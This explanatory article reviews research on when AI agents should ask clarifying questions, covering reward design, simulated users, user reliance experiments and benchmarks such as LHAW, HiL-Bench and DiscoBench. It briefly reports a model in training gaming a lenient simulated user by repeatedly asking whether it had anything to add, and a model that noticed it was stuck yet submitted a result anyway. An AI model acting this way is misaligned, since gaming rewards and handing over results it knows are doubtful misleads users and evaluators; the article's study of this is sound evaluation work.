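De Min and colleagues then trained two of the models by reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a useful request earned r, and anything else earned 0. Suppose the model's best guess has a probability p of being right. Guessing then earns p on average and a request earns r, so the model should ask whenever p is below r. The value of r determines how often that happens:

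| Reward for a request (r) | Best guess 30% likely | Best guess 60% likely | Best guess 95% likely | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Answer | Answer | Answer | Never asks |
| 0.5 | Ask | Answer | Answer | Asks when a guess would probably be wrong |
| 0.75 | Ask | Ask | Answer | Asks unless fairly sure |
| 1 | Ask | Ask | Ask | Always asks |

This is equivalent to the confidence threshold 1 − c/U from decision theory. Setting r to 0.75 gives a request for help a penalty of a quarter of the value of a correct answer, and setting it to 1 gives it no penalty.

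A developer who penalizes errors more heavily will also get more questions. If a wrong answer earned −1 instead of 0, guessing would earn 2p − 1 on average. With r at 0.5, the model should then ask whenever p is below 0.75.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B behaved much as expected from the table. Its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 37.4% with r at 0.5 and to 38.6% with r at 0.75, and it made about one request per picture. With r at 1, it made 15 requests per picture and rarely answered. On one set of video images, its accuracy was 55.6% with r at 0.75 and 5.4% with r at 1.

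The other model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, didn't fit the prediction. With r at 1, it made only 3.7 requests per picture, and its accuracy rose from 4.5% to 40.7%. If r is 1, a model that is certain of its answer earns the same reward for asking as for answering, so its habits before training may determine which it learns. This model had seldom asked for help, but developers can't count on a model starting that way, so r should be below 1.

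Both models did better than the best model without this training, OpenAI's o4-mini, which reached 34.0%. The comparison favours them, since their training used this kind of multiple-choice test. But that training covered only two of the seven image sets, and they improved on the others as well. Both still scored far below the 75% to 81% they reached with clear pictures. On the objects hidden behind blocks, Qwen's accuracy with r at 0.75 was only 13.6%.

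Rewarding a model for recognizing its own uncertainty isn't enough. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), agents played game-like tasks in which they had to decide when to stop gathering information and answer. When the reward depended only on the accuracy of the agent's stated beliefs, training changed its scores on three sets of tasks from 24.5 to 24.6, 18.2 to 14.6, and 34.0 to 19.7. Rewarding the decision to continue or answer was what improved performance. An agent that can ask clarifying questions faces the same decision, although the agents in this study didn't question users.

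### What simulated users teach wrongly

Training requires thousands of conversations, so developers usually have a language model play the user. This simulated user is patient and answers fully, and the model being trained can learn bad habits from it. In early experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, the simulated customer answered any vague question by revealing the next part of its goal. The model being trained soon learned to earn high rewards by repeatedly asking whether the customer had anything to add.

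The researchers switched to a strict simulated customer that replies "No, that's all" to vague questions. This stopped the trick, but it may teach the clarifier the opposite error of avoiding open questions, such as what a report is for, even when they would be the most useful.

A patient simulated user makes questions look more valuable than they are, because real users' replies are less reliable. Some training setups also don't penalize asking. In *UserRL*'s version of τ-Bench, the penalty for each step is zero by default.

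Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much the choice of simulated user matters to real people. They trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person. Another was a model they had trained on messages from real users, which were more often ambiguous or incomplete. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks and chose between two assistants' replies at each turn.

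Training with the role-playing model raised automatic judges' scores for the assistant from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that model. But people preferred this assistant to the untrained one only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the realistic user to the untrained one 58% of the time.

In a separate automatic test, a larger role-playing model brought no clear benefit, but a larger model trained on real messages produced a better assistant. Giving the role-player varied personalities, such as an impatient one, helped somewhat but didn't close the gap. A more capable model may write more fluently without behaving more like a hurried manager.

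The study measured which replies people preferred in writing tasks, so it doesn't directly show how simulated users affect clarifying questions. The effect could well be larger for clarifying questions, because their value depends on how the user responds. Developers who have records of real conversations can train the simulated user on them, including replies in which people ignored a question, misread it or answered only part of it.

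## How being asked changes users' trust and reliance

Unlike a simulated user, who has nothing more to do after answering the agent's question, the sales manager still has to decide whether the finished report is right. A question about the quarter might make her check the dates more closely because it drew her attention to them, or less closely because she assumes the agent now has them right. An experiment from November 2026 found the second effect, but it did not show up in participants' answers to questions about trust.

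### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's stated attitude that a system is dependable. Reliance is acting on its output, such as by forwarding a report unchanged. This saves time if the report is correct, but is over-reliance if it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) recommends measuring trust and reliance separately, because someone may have to rely on a system they have little trust in.

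Trust predicts reliance to some extent. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had doctors diagnose written cases with a simulated AI assistant and rate their trust in it after each case. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Users' trust and reliance are only loosely connected. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire explained about 18% of the variation in how often people followed an AI system's advice.

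*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) even found lower trust alongside greater reliance. Its 407 participants decided whether to approve a budget for flood barriers in an invented city. Experts recommended the budget, and an AI assistant then argued against it. Most of the people who had first approved the budget changed their minds. Those who rated their own knowledge of AI highly trusted the assistant's competence less than other participants did but were more likely to follow it, so a trust questionnaire alone would have made them look like the most cautious users.

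Convenience is one reason people rely on AI they don't trust. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students about their use of AI. One called it terrible at maths but still used it when stuck at 2 a.m., because no one else was available.

To find out how clarifying questions affect reliance, researchers have to observe how people use the AI system's answers, including some that are wrong.

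### An experiment with planted errors

*Is That Clear?* reports an online experiment of this kind with 180 people. Each participant made three of six everyday decisions, such as renting an apartment, buying a car or choosing a smart lock. Every decision had three parts, each combining a fixed requirement with an open preference. For example, the lock had to be in place within a week, but participants could choose to install it themselves or pay someone else to do it.

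All participants sent the assistant the same prewritten request. The assistant then asked half of them about their preferences in two of the three parts. It answered the other half without asking any questions. The researchers had prepared the paragraphs of every answer in advance. Each participant saw three answers, one that met all the requirements and two that each broke one requirement.

The wrong paragraphs still followed participants' stated preferences. Someone who wanted to install the lock herself read that she could, but also that the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements were on the screen beside the answer, so she could find the error by comparing them. The instructions told participants to evaluate each answer against the requirements but did not mention errors.

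Participants could either accept an answer unchanged or mark the paragraphs they wanted to change and write a request to the assistant. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the questions had no effect.

| | No questions | Two questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds | 0.003 |
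| Average time deciding what to do with it | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds | 0.024 |
| All answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% | 0.024 |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| Wrong answers for which the participant's request named the error | 38% | 30% | 0.14 |
| Wrong answers for which the participant later reported noticing the error | 50% | 40% | 0.075 |

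People who had answered questions spent less time reviewing the assistant's answers and accepted more of them, including more of the wrong ones. Their average review time was 32% shorter, but this probably exaggerates the difference, because some people in the group without questions took very long. The researchers' statistical model, which gives such people less weight, estimates that questions shortened the review by 23%. Some of the time saved on the decision must also come from fewer people writing requests.

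The groups did not differ clearly on any of the three survey items about trust, but they did on other ratings. On seven-point scales, people who had answered questions rated the assistant higher for understanding their needs (5.4 against 4.9) and were more satisfied with it (5.3 against 4.9). They also felt less need to double-check its answers (5.1 against 5.7).

Of the people who had answered questions, 81% agreed that doing so made them trust the final answer more. They may have meant that particular answer rather than the assistant in general, because their average confidence in using an answer unchanged was also higher, at 68 out of 100 compared with 61.

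### More acceptance, but no clear loss of judgement

Participants accepted more answers, both correct and wrong, when the system asked questions. They accepted 76% of the correct answers, up from 61% without questions, and 52% of the wrong ones, up from 39%. The gap between the two was similar, at 24 percentage points with questions and 22 without, so the results don't show that questions made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The share of errors that participants named fell from 38% to 30%, but the study was too small to reliably detect an eight-point difference, so the drop could be real or due to chance.

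Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the answers fitted people's wishes better. In the group without questions, the researchers picked an option at random for each of the three preferences. If each participant preferred one option in every pair, one answer in eight matched all three preferences without questions, and half did after two questions. Accordingly, participants requested a different option as a matter of taste for 11% of answers with questions and 19% without.

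The experiment also leaves out the main benefit of asking. The researchers fixed the share of wrong answers at two in three for both groups, whereas in normal use questions should make wrong answers rarer. If acceptance of wrong answers rises from 39% to 52%, users will accept fewer errors overall only if the questions prevent more than a quarter of them:

$$
1 - \frac{0.39}{0.52} = 0.25
$$

Suppose an agent that never asks questions gets 20 out of 100 reports wrong, and users accept about eight of those. If asking questions reduced the number of wrong reports to 15, users would still accept about eight of them. If it reduced the number to ten, they would accept about five.

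Some questions easily pass this test. When Pu and colleagues' agents could ask about deleted details, their failure rate fell by about two thirds. The clarifier trained on retail and airline tasks reduced failures by only about 5%, so its questions might leave users accepting more errors than before. This comparison is rough because people would probably accept wrong results at different rates on those tasks.

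### Errors in the parts already discussed

The effect depended on where the error was. For the group that answered questions, one of the two wrong answers had an error in a part the assistant had asked about, and the other had an error in the part it hadn't asked about. The table compares the results for both with those of the group that received no questions.

| | No questions at all | Error in a part without a question | Error in a part with a question |
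|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole answer unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Left the wrong paragraph unchanged | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Named the error in a written request | 38% | 37% | 23% |
| Later reported noticing the error | 50% | 43% | 37% |

In the first three rows, the figures for errors in parts without a question are close to those for people who got no questions. Nearly all the extra errors that people accepted were therefore in the parts the questions covered. Harder errors can't explain this, because each error appeared equally often in parts with and without a question. The last row is less certain, since the difference between 43% and 37% could easily be chance.

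In these cases, the question and the error were about different things. The assistant asked who should install the lock, but the error was about when the bracket would arrive. Similarly, after choosing February to April, the manager may see those months in her report's title and overlook that the April figures stop on the 20th.

At the end of the study, the researchers explained the planted errors and asked participants whether they had noticed them. People who said they had noticed an error had left the wrong paragraph unchanged in 24% of cases. Those who said they had only suspected a problem had left it unchanged in 90% of cases, about the same as people who had noticed nothing. Participants answered from memory after hearing about the errors, so some may have said they had noticed an error when they had not.

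### Why people checked less

One possible explanation is that answering a question makes that part of the task feel settled, much as people in conversation move on once they have shown that they understand each other. Another is that people look less critically at a paragraph that follows their own choice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI system's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less. Participants who had already thought about the options may also have read faster, but that wouldn't explain why they accepted more errors.

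The experiment can't separate the first two explanations, because the assistant followed every stated preference, so everyone who answered questions also received a partly personalized answer. The experiment does rule out the simpler explanation that people rejected errors elsewhere only because they disliked the option in the paragraph containing the error. Both kinds of wrong answer had one paragraph with a randomly chosen option, so disliking that option should have lowered acceptance of both by about the same amount. An option that matched people's preferences could still make them read a paragraph less carefully.

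Yazan and colleagues tested a different kind of personalization, in which the assistant explained its arguments in terms of the user's job, studies or hobbies, and found no detectable effect on reliance. This is only weak evidence against the second explanation, because giving an accountant an analogy from accounting is different from giving them a recommendation that follows their own choice.

A third group, whose assistant already had their preferences on file and followed them without asking, would help show why people who answered questions checked less. If this group checked just as little, personalization would be the cause, and an agent that remembers preferences would have the same problem as one that asks.

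The size of the effect may also be different outside the experiment. Participants didn't have to live in the apartment or pay for the car, and people might check more carefully when they bear the consequences. The answers were also only about 200 words long, and people might check a twenty-page answer less carefully. The experiment also used errors that are fairly easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that contradicted the assistant's source. Users may miss most factual errors whether or not the assistant asks questions.

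### Satisfaction and effort

People generally like it when a system asks about their situation. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues compared the standard version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with one they had trained to ask clarifying questions. In their main test, 130 people discussed a health question of their own with both versions, in random order.

Participants were more satisfied with the version that asked clarifying questions, including with its helpfulness and how well it adapted to their situation. When they compared the two versions directly, they preferred it for helpfulness and adaptation, but had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, or which version they would use next time. Conversations about the causes of symptoms took about five turns with the version that asked and just over three with the standard one.

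The layout may account for part of the preference. The version that asked questions showed its current answer in a separate column, so the questions were easy to see. In an earlier round, the questions came in the middle or at the end of a long answer, and only one of ten people answered them directly. One participant thought they were rhetorical. Sayres and colleagues also told participants not to act on the answers and did not measure whether they checked them, so the high ratings don't show whether people read more or less carefully.

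Research on search engines also finds benefits, but the evidence is weaker. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) found 16.6% less dissatisfaction in sessions where people used a clarifying question than in the search engine's sessions overall. People choose whether to use such a question, and those who do may differ from the rest. According to the paper, the comparison isn't completely representative.

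Users' satisfaction is poor evidence that clarifying questions have improved the answers. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) describes a study of voice search in which clarification improved people's experience even when the system performed no better. In *Is That Clear?*, two thirds of the answers were wrong whether or not people had been asked questions, but those who had answered questions were more satisfied.

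Many users are willing to answer quite a few questions. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people looked for products by answering a system's questions, 11 to 21 on average. This fits the older finding that 30 or more are too many. Between 66% and 84% found the system helpful, though some gave up because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant.

However, 12% to 17% of their answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for. A careful review can catch such mistakes, but people may miss them if they assume that the parts they answered questions about are settled.

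*Is That Clear?* cites a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues in which clarifying questions increased users' trust and confidence but could also demand more mental effort. In the paper's own experiment, only 17% of the people who had answered questions agreed that this took extra effort. That is not surprising, because they had just two questions per decision, each with two options.

### Whether questions make people think more

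Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that clarifying questions keep people thinking. In Semafor's *Jack Clark* (2026), he described the questions the company's chatbot, Claude, has begun to ask as "forcing a person to engage their brain more and claim some agency back". He added that future chatbots might withhold an answer until users contribute their own ideas, although Anthropic doesn't yet plan to build this.

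Clark is probably right about the moment when the user answers. In *Is That Clear?*, participants who were asked questions had to make choices such as whether a quiet hotel was worth a longer walk with their bags. Those who weren't asked could leave that choice to the assistant.

But once the answer arrived, people who had answered questions spent about 26 seconds less reviewing it and 21 seconds less deciding what to do. They also reported having fewer requirements and preferences to keep track of. The researchers don't report how long people spent on the questions, so people may have done more or less thinking overall. The questions seem to have shifted people's attention towards what they wanted and away from whether the answer provided it.

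Users' control over the result changed in a similar way. People who chose between two hotels had more control than people whose hotel the researchers picked at random. But people who accept a lock that can't be installed in time, not noticing that the assistant ignored their deadline, have lost some control.

The experiment only partly tests Clark's claim. He was responding to the concern that reliance on AI will weaken people's ability to reason, but most participants finished the study in under half an hour. Contributing one's own idea also takes more thought than picking one of two options, so it might have a different effect on how people check the answer. Semafor doubts that users want the extra friction.

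A question also delays the answer, and the delay itself could affect people. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* suggests that designers could use pauses to encourage reflection, but warns that people may assume a slower answer is better and trust it too much.

### Designs that keep users checking

Participants in *Is That Clear?* had their requirements beside the answer and still accepted many of the errors, so displaying requirements somewhere on the screen is evidently not enough. An agent might help more by restating each requirement in its answer, directly above the paragraph that has to meet it. For example, "Installation within one week" would appear just before "the bracket takes two weeks to arrive". The experiment did not test this layout.

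The researchers also propose that systems mark which parts of an answer follow the user's replies, which requirements the system has checked, and which points it has assumed. The manager's report might begin with "February to April: your choice. Returned orders left out: checked. All regions: assumed." This proposal is also untested, and the researchers warn that marking a whole topic as covered could make people check it even less.

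Studies of citations give some reason for that worry. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarizes research in which access to sources sometimes helped people identify wrong answers, but citations could also increase trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. People who look at the evidence may be those who already have doubts. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, use of the underlying evidence was associated with lower trust scores, and one participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

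Cautious wording can either discourage or encourage reliance. *Is That Clear?* cites a study in which people relied less on answers that expressed uncertainty in the first person. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite among 51 gig drivers using a tool that recommended working hours. Hedged statements about what a driver would earn "on average" made them more willing to rely on the tool, even when they had little trust in it. An agent that adds "probably" to its report may therefore reassure a user when it should prompt her to check the report.

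There is better evidence for prompting people to reconsider an answer, although the tests did not involve clarifying questions. Srinivasan and Thomason gave people reasons why the AI's advice might be wrong when their trust was high, and reasons in its favour when their trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance (accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice) by up to 38%. Forced pauses also made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but did not stop them from rejecting correct advice.

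After clarifying questions, this method needs a trigger other than the user's level of trust. Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants to rate their trust after every problem, because their attempts to estimate it from behaviour alone were not accurate enough. Even accurate ratings might not help here, because questions raised acceptance without a clear change in general trust. The agent could instead use its own question as the trigger. For example, before the manager sends the report to the board, the agent could ask her to compare the April figures with her requirement for complete months.

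Such a prompt takes more of the user's time. Earlier research cited in *Is That Clear?* found that interventions of this kind can reduce over-reliance but that people rate them less favourably. The agent should therefore use them only for reports in which an error would do real harm.

The agent can also check its own answer against the requirements, especially the parts it asked about. The researchers also propose this check, which takes none of the user's time, but they haven't tested it. The check should cover the other parts of the answer too, since people who had answered questions also accepted 43% of the answers with an error there. A model that has missed a deadline once may miss it again when it rereads its own text, so a simple program that compares the delivery date with the deadline would be more reliable.

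Users can learn when to rely on an assistant if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, a model that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right.

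The manager seldom gets such feedback, because a report on the wrong months looks much like a correct one. If the finance department corrects a figure later, the agent can tell her which paragraph was wrong and remind her that she had accepted it. Jones and colleagues tested only immediate feedback, and she may learn less from a correction that arrives three weeks later.

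## Testing whether a system asks well

An agent preparing a sales report for a manager can get it right because it asked which quarter she meant or because it guessed correctly. A test that checks only the finished report gives both cases the same score. Someone choosing an agent for a sales department also needs to know whether it asks when it should and how much of people's time its questions take.

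### What to measure

A test needs some requests that lack something essential and some that are complete, along with a record of what each unclear request leaves out. The tester can then count:

- unclear requests on which the agent asks about the missing detail (as a share of all gaps, this is its recall)
- complete requests on which it goes ahead without asking
- questions that concern a real gap (as a share of all its questions, this is its precision)
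- tasks it completes after a useful answer
- questions the user has to answer, and the time they take

An agent may fail after a good answer because the task is too hard for it, so the tester should also run it on a version of the request that leaves nothing out. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) makes this comparison for planning tasks in which some facts are hidden. When the models had every fact, their first plans had a loss of 0.03 to 0.26, where lower is better. The loss was 0.60 to 0.98 when they had to ask for the hidden facts, so most of it came from what they failed to find out. But on one set of hard tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a loss of 0.59 even with every fact, so a poor result there is weaker evidence that it asked poor questions.

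The test should record what the agent does as well as how it judges a request. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often recognize an ambiguous question when told to look for ambiguity, but showed no doubt when only asked to answer. Models given retrieved documents asked for clarification less often, whether or not the question was ambiguous, so a tester should give the agent the same files it will have in actual use.

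### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose a company tests two agents on 100 past requests, of which 40 lack an essential detail and 60 are complete. Each agent asks at most one question per request.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Unclear requests on which it asked about the gap | 36 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Complete requests on which it asked anyway | 36 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
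| Tasks completed after a useful answer | 27 of 36 | 9 of 10 |
| Unclear requests on which it guessed and succeeded | 1 of 4 | 9 of 30 |
| Complete requests it carried out correctly | 42 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| Questions the user had to answer | 72 | 12 |

A asks too many questions. Half of them were needless, but dropping those would probably leave its success rate at 70%. Its main weakness is carrying out the tasks, since it failed on 18 requests that had no missing information. B is better at the tasks but asks too few questions, and it guessed wrong on 21 of the 30 gaps it didn't ask about. If it had asked about all 30 and done as well as it did after its other questions, it would have completed 88 tasks.

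F1, which combines precision and recall, is 0.64 for A and 0.38 for B. The company might still prefer B as it stands, because B produces the same number of correct reports with 60 fewer questions. That would be a mistake if B's errors do more harm, for example because the finance department would catch A's faulty sums but not B's wrong quarters.

Precision also depends on the share of requests that are unclear. If only 10 of 100 requests were unclear and A asked at the same rates as before, it would ask 9 useful questions and 54 needless ones, and its precision would fall from 50% to 14%. A test containing only unclear requests would not reveal this problem.

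### Removing details from complete requests

Pu and colleagues' benchmark, LHAW, contains 285 tasks made by removing information from complete requests. They comprise 100 tool-use tasks, 100 software repairs and 85 office tasks. A language model proposed what to remove, and the researchers then ran agents on each shortened request several times and classed the gap by the results:

| Class | What happened when agents could not ask | Tasks |
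|---|---|---|
| Critical | Every attempt failed | 121 |
| Divergent | Some attempts succeeded and the outcomes varied | 94 |
| Harmless | Every attempt succeeded | 70 |

This method classifies a gap by its effect, so a request may look vague and still count as harmless. But the classes depend on the agents in the trials, since a better agent might work out a detail that these could not. Some gaps in the office tasks may also look critical because the task was too hard, as the models completed only 54% to 69% of those tasks even with the full requests.

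The researchers then compared five models with and without access to a simulated user. They counted a task as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tool use: attempts with a question | Tool use: success without and with questions | Repairs: attempts with a question | Repairs: success without and with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% → 78% | – | – |
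| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% → 72% | 12% | 69% → 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

In another table in the paper, Gemini 3 Pro's tool-use success rate with questions is 77%. Sonnet asked often during tool use but rarely during software repairs, so a tester can't assume that an agent will ask as often in one kind of work as in another.

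GPT-5.2 gained the most from asking, but it also asked too often. A fifth of the tool-use tasks had harmless gaps, and GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of all attempts, so it must have asked in at least 85% of the attempts where the gap was harmless. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet both gained 32 percentage points on the tool-use tasks. Pu and colleagues divide this gain by the number of questions and get 0.07 points per question for GPT-5.2 and 0.17 for Sonnet, so GPT-5.2 needed more than twice as many questions for the same gain.

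A high average gain per question isn't always a good sign, because an agent can achieve it by asking only the few most valuable questions. Pu and colleagues gave Sonnet different descriptions of the user and measured its average score, with credit for partly completed tasks. When the prompt described a busy executive, Sonnet asked 124 questions in 300 attempts and its score rose by 16.7 points. With no description, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When the prompt said that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The first 62 additional questions added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3. Whether those 80 were worth asking depends on the value of the user's time.

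A language model also looked for faults in the attempts that included questions. It found that GPT-5.2 over-asked in 38% of these attempts and under-asked in 21%, while Gemini 3 Flash over-asked in 8% and under-asked in 31%. It also judged that GPT-5.2 misinterpreted a reply in 30% of its attempts. The most common fault was poor question quality, mainly because agents combined several questions into one. However, grouping questions can also mean fewer interruptions for a busy user.

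### Gaps that appear during the work

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), agents discover most gaps in a task only after they have started it. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" seems clear until the agent finds that the database records how long each stop took but nothing defines "quick". The benchmark has 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks, with 1,131 gaps in total. About 42% of the gaps are missing facts, 36% are ambiguities and 22% are contradictions. Human annotators created the gaps, and reviewers checked that agents could not guess or look up the answers.

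To confirm that agents have to explore, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests without access to the databases. The model asked questions about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore.

The agents put their questions to a program that gives the missing information if the question targets a gap and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The researchers score the questions with Ask-F1:

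$$
\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}
$$

Ask-F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R). If an agent resolves four of five gaps but 46 of its 50 questions are irrelevant, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. The formula penalizes irrelevant questions but not repeated ones, because a second question about the same gap still counts as relevant.

| Model | Databases: success with full information | Databases: success when it had to ask | Databases: Ask-F1 | Software: success with full information | Software: success when it had to ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
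|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The low success rates make the agents look worse at noticing gaps than they were, because a task has three to five gaps and the agent must resolve all of them to succeed. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all four gaps in a typical task in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it would do so at least once in 36% of tasks, close to the 39.3% that Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks.

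The models failed in different ways. Trinh and colleagues report that the GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing. Opus 4.6 often did notice. In 45% of the database-task failures where its actions did not fit the user's request, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted a result anyway. Asking for help would have been more useful.

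Two real models resemble the invented agents A and B. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, reports similar success rates across both kinds of task for GLM-5.1 (21.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (20.3%). But GLM-5.1's Ask-F1 was 30%, against Gemini's 43%, and 77% of GLM-5.1's questions addressed none of the gaps. A buyer comparing only success rates would not know that GLM-5.1 wastes far more of its questions.

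Newer models score much higher. The same page lists Claude Opus 4.7 first with 27.7%, while a later ranking by Scale Labs puts Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.7, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.3. The later scores are probably also success rates, though the ranking doesn't label them. It doesn't include Ask-F1 either, so the newer models may ask more or fewer needless questions. Developers may also have trained their models on similar tasks, since 200 of the 300 are public. In an experiment by Trinh and colleagues, training a smaller model to ask relevant questions raised its Ask-F1 on new database tasks from 18% to 46%.

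High scores on HiL-Bench don't show that an agent will ask without encouragement, because the prompt tells it that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was among the models that seldom asked in Li and colleagues' browser tests. HiL-Bench also has no complete requests, so it can't measure whether an agent asks questions when nothing is missing.

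### Searching instead of asking

An agent that looks things up on the web can respond to an unclear request by searching again and again. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, study this with DiscoBench, a set of 211 mostly Chinese questions that take several steps to answer. The questions contain 463 ambiguities of four kinds:

| Kind | What is unclear | Number |
|---|---|---|
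| Entity | Several people or things fit the description | 176 |
| Factual error | The question contains a false statement | 125 |
| Version | The answer depends on the date or edition | 109 |
| Criteria | The question does not say how to rank or judge something | 53 |

Some steps are unambiguous, so the benchmark can count needless questions as well as missed ones. Of the 11 models Tao and colleagues tested, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest accuracy at 43.1%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 40.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 39.8%. When the researchers removed the ambiguities, Gemini's accuracy rose to 81.0%, so much of the difficulty came from unclear wording.

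For nine models, the researchers compared what happened at ambiguous steps, depending on how the agent had behaved:

| Behaviour | Average share of steps passed |
|---|---|
| Guessed without much searching | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |

Repeated searching did worse than guessing in eight of the nine models. Agents probably searched longer on harder steps, so the searching itself may not have caused the worse results. But the comparison does show that searching longer is a poor substitute for asking when only the user knows the missing fact. The success rate after a question is higher than it would be in practice, because the researchers gave the simulated user a prepared clue to settle each ambiguity.

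An agent can ask good questions and still ask far too few. Qwen3.6-Max asked 0.07 questions per task, and 89.5% of its clarifications led to a correct next step, while MiniMax-M2.7 asked 0.61 per task, and 60.7% of its clarifications led to one. Measuring only how well models detect ambiguity would have overstated the benefit of a prompt that warned them about it. The warning raised the average F1 for detection from 45.3% to 64.9%, but average accuracy rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions after the warning and was slightly less accurate.

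### Knowing when there is enough information

An agent that has asked a good question may still stop too soon. Suppose it has to identify a swimming animal that could be a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle. It learns that the animal has no gills and lays eggs, and answers "penguin". Even if this is right, the agent was guessing, because a turtle also fits.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, uses this example and proposes a measure called final sufficiency. It records whether the information an agent has collected leaves only one possible answer, regardless of what the agent then says. The penguin answer would count as accurate but not sufficient. The study tests each problem with the same starting information but different correct answers, to make guessing less effective.

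The benchmark has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. The main models tested were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, two versions of Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20B. Some tests included Gemini 3.1 Pro and several other models. These models are all older than GPT-6 Astra, so the results may understate what current models can do.

On logic problems, the models almost always detected that something was missing but underestimated how much. When a problem lacked two facts, they were about four times as likely to choose a number that was too low as one that was too high. Telling them the correct number helped only a little, because they still had trouble choosing which facts to ask for. They could solve the problems when given the missing facts, so their main difficulty was identifying the facts they needed.

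In logic problems, a poor first question did little harm if the agent kept asking questions. Twelve of 14 models collected enough information at nearly the same rate, within five percentage points, whether they asked for a needed fact on the first turn or only on the second. But in medical problems, models that asked questions in the wrong order were less accurate even when they eventually obtained every necessary fact. For example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination should come next.

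The sales agent could also stop asking too soon. Suppose it needs to know which quarter to cover and how to treat returned orders, but asks only about the quarter. Once the manager answers, the agent may look ready to start. A test would not reveal this problem if each request were missing only one detail. But Huang, Zhang and colleagues treat every question as equally burdensome, so a tester would still have to decide whether a second question is worth the manager's time.

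### What these tests leave out

LHAW, HiL-Bench and DiscoBench use programs in place of users. LHAW's simulated user answers questions about the deleted text and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement. HiL-Bench's program would probably dismiss a useful open question, such as "What will you use the report for?", as irrelevant. Real people also give wrong answers, as in the product-search study described earlier. A benchmark in which every relevant answer is correct can't test whether an agent would notice a wrong one.

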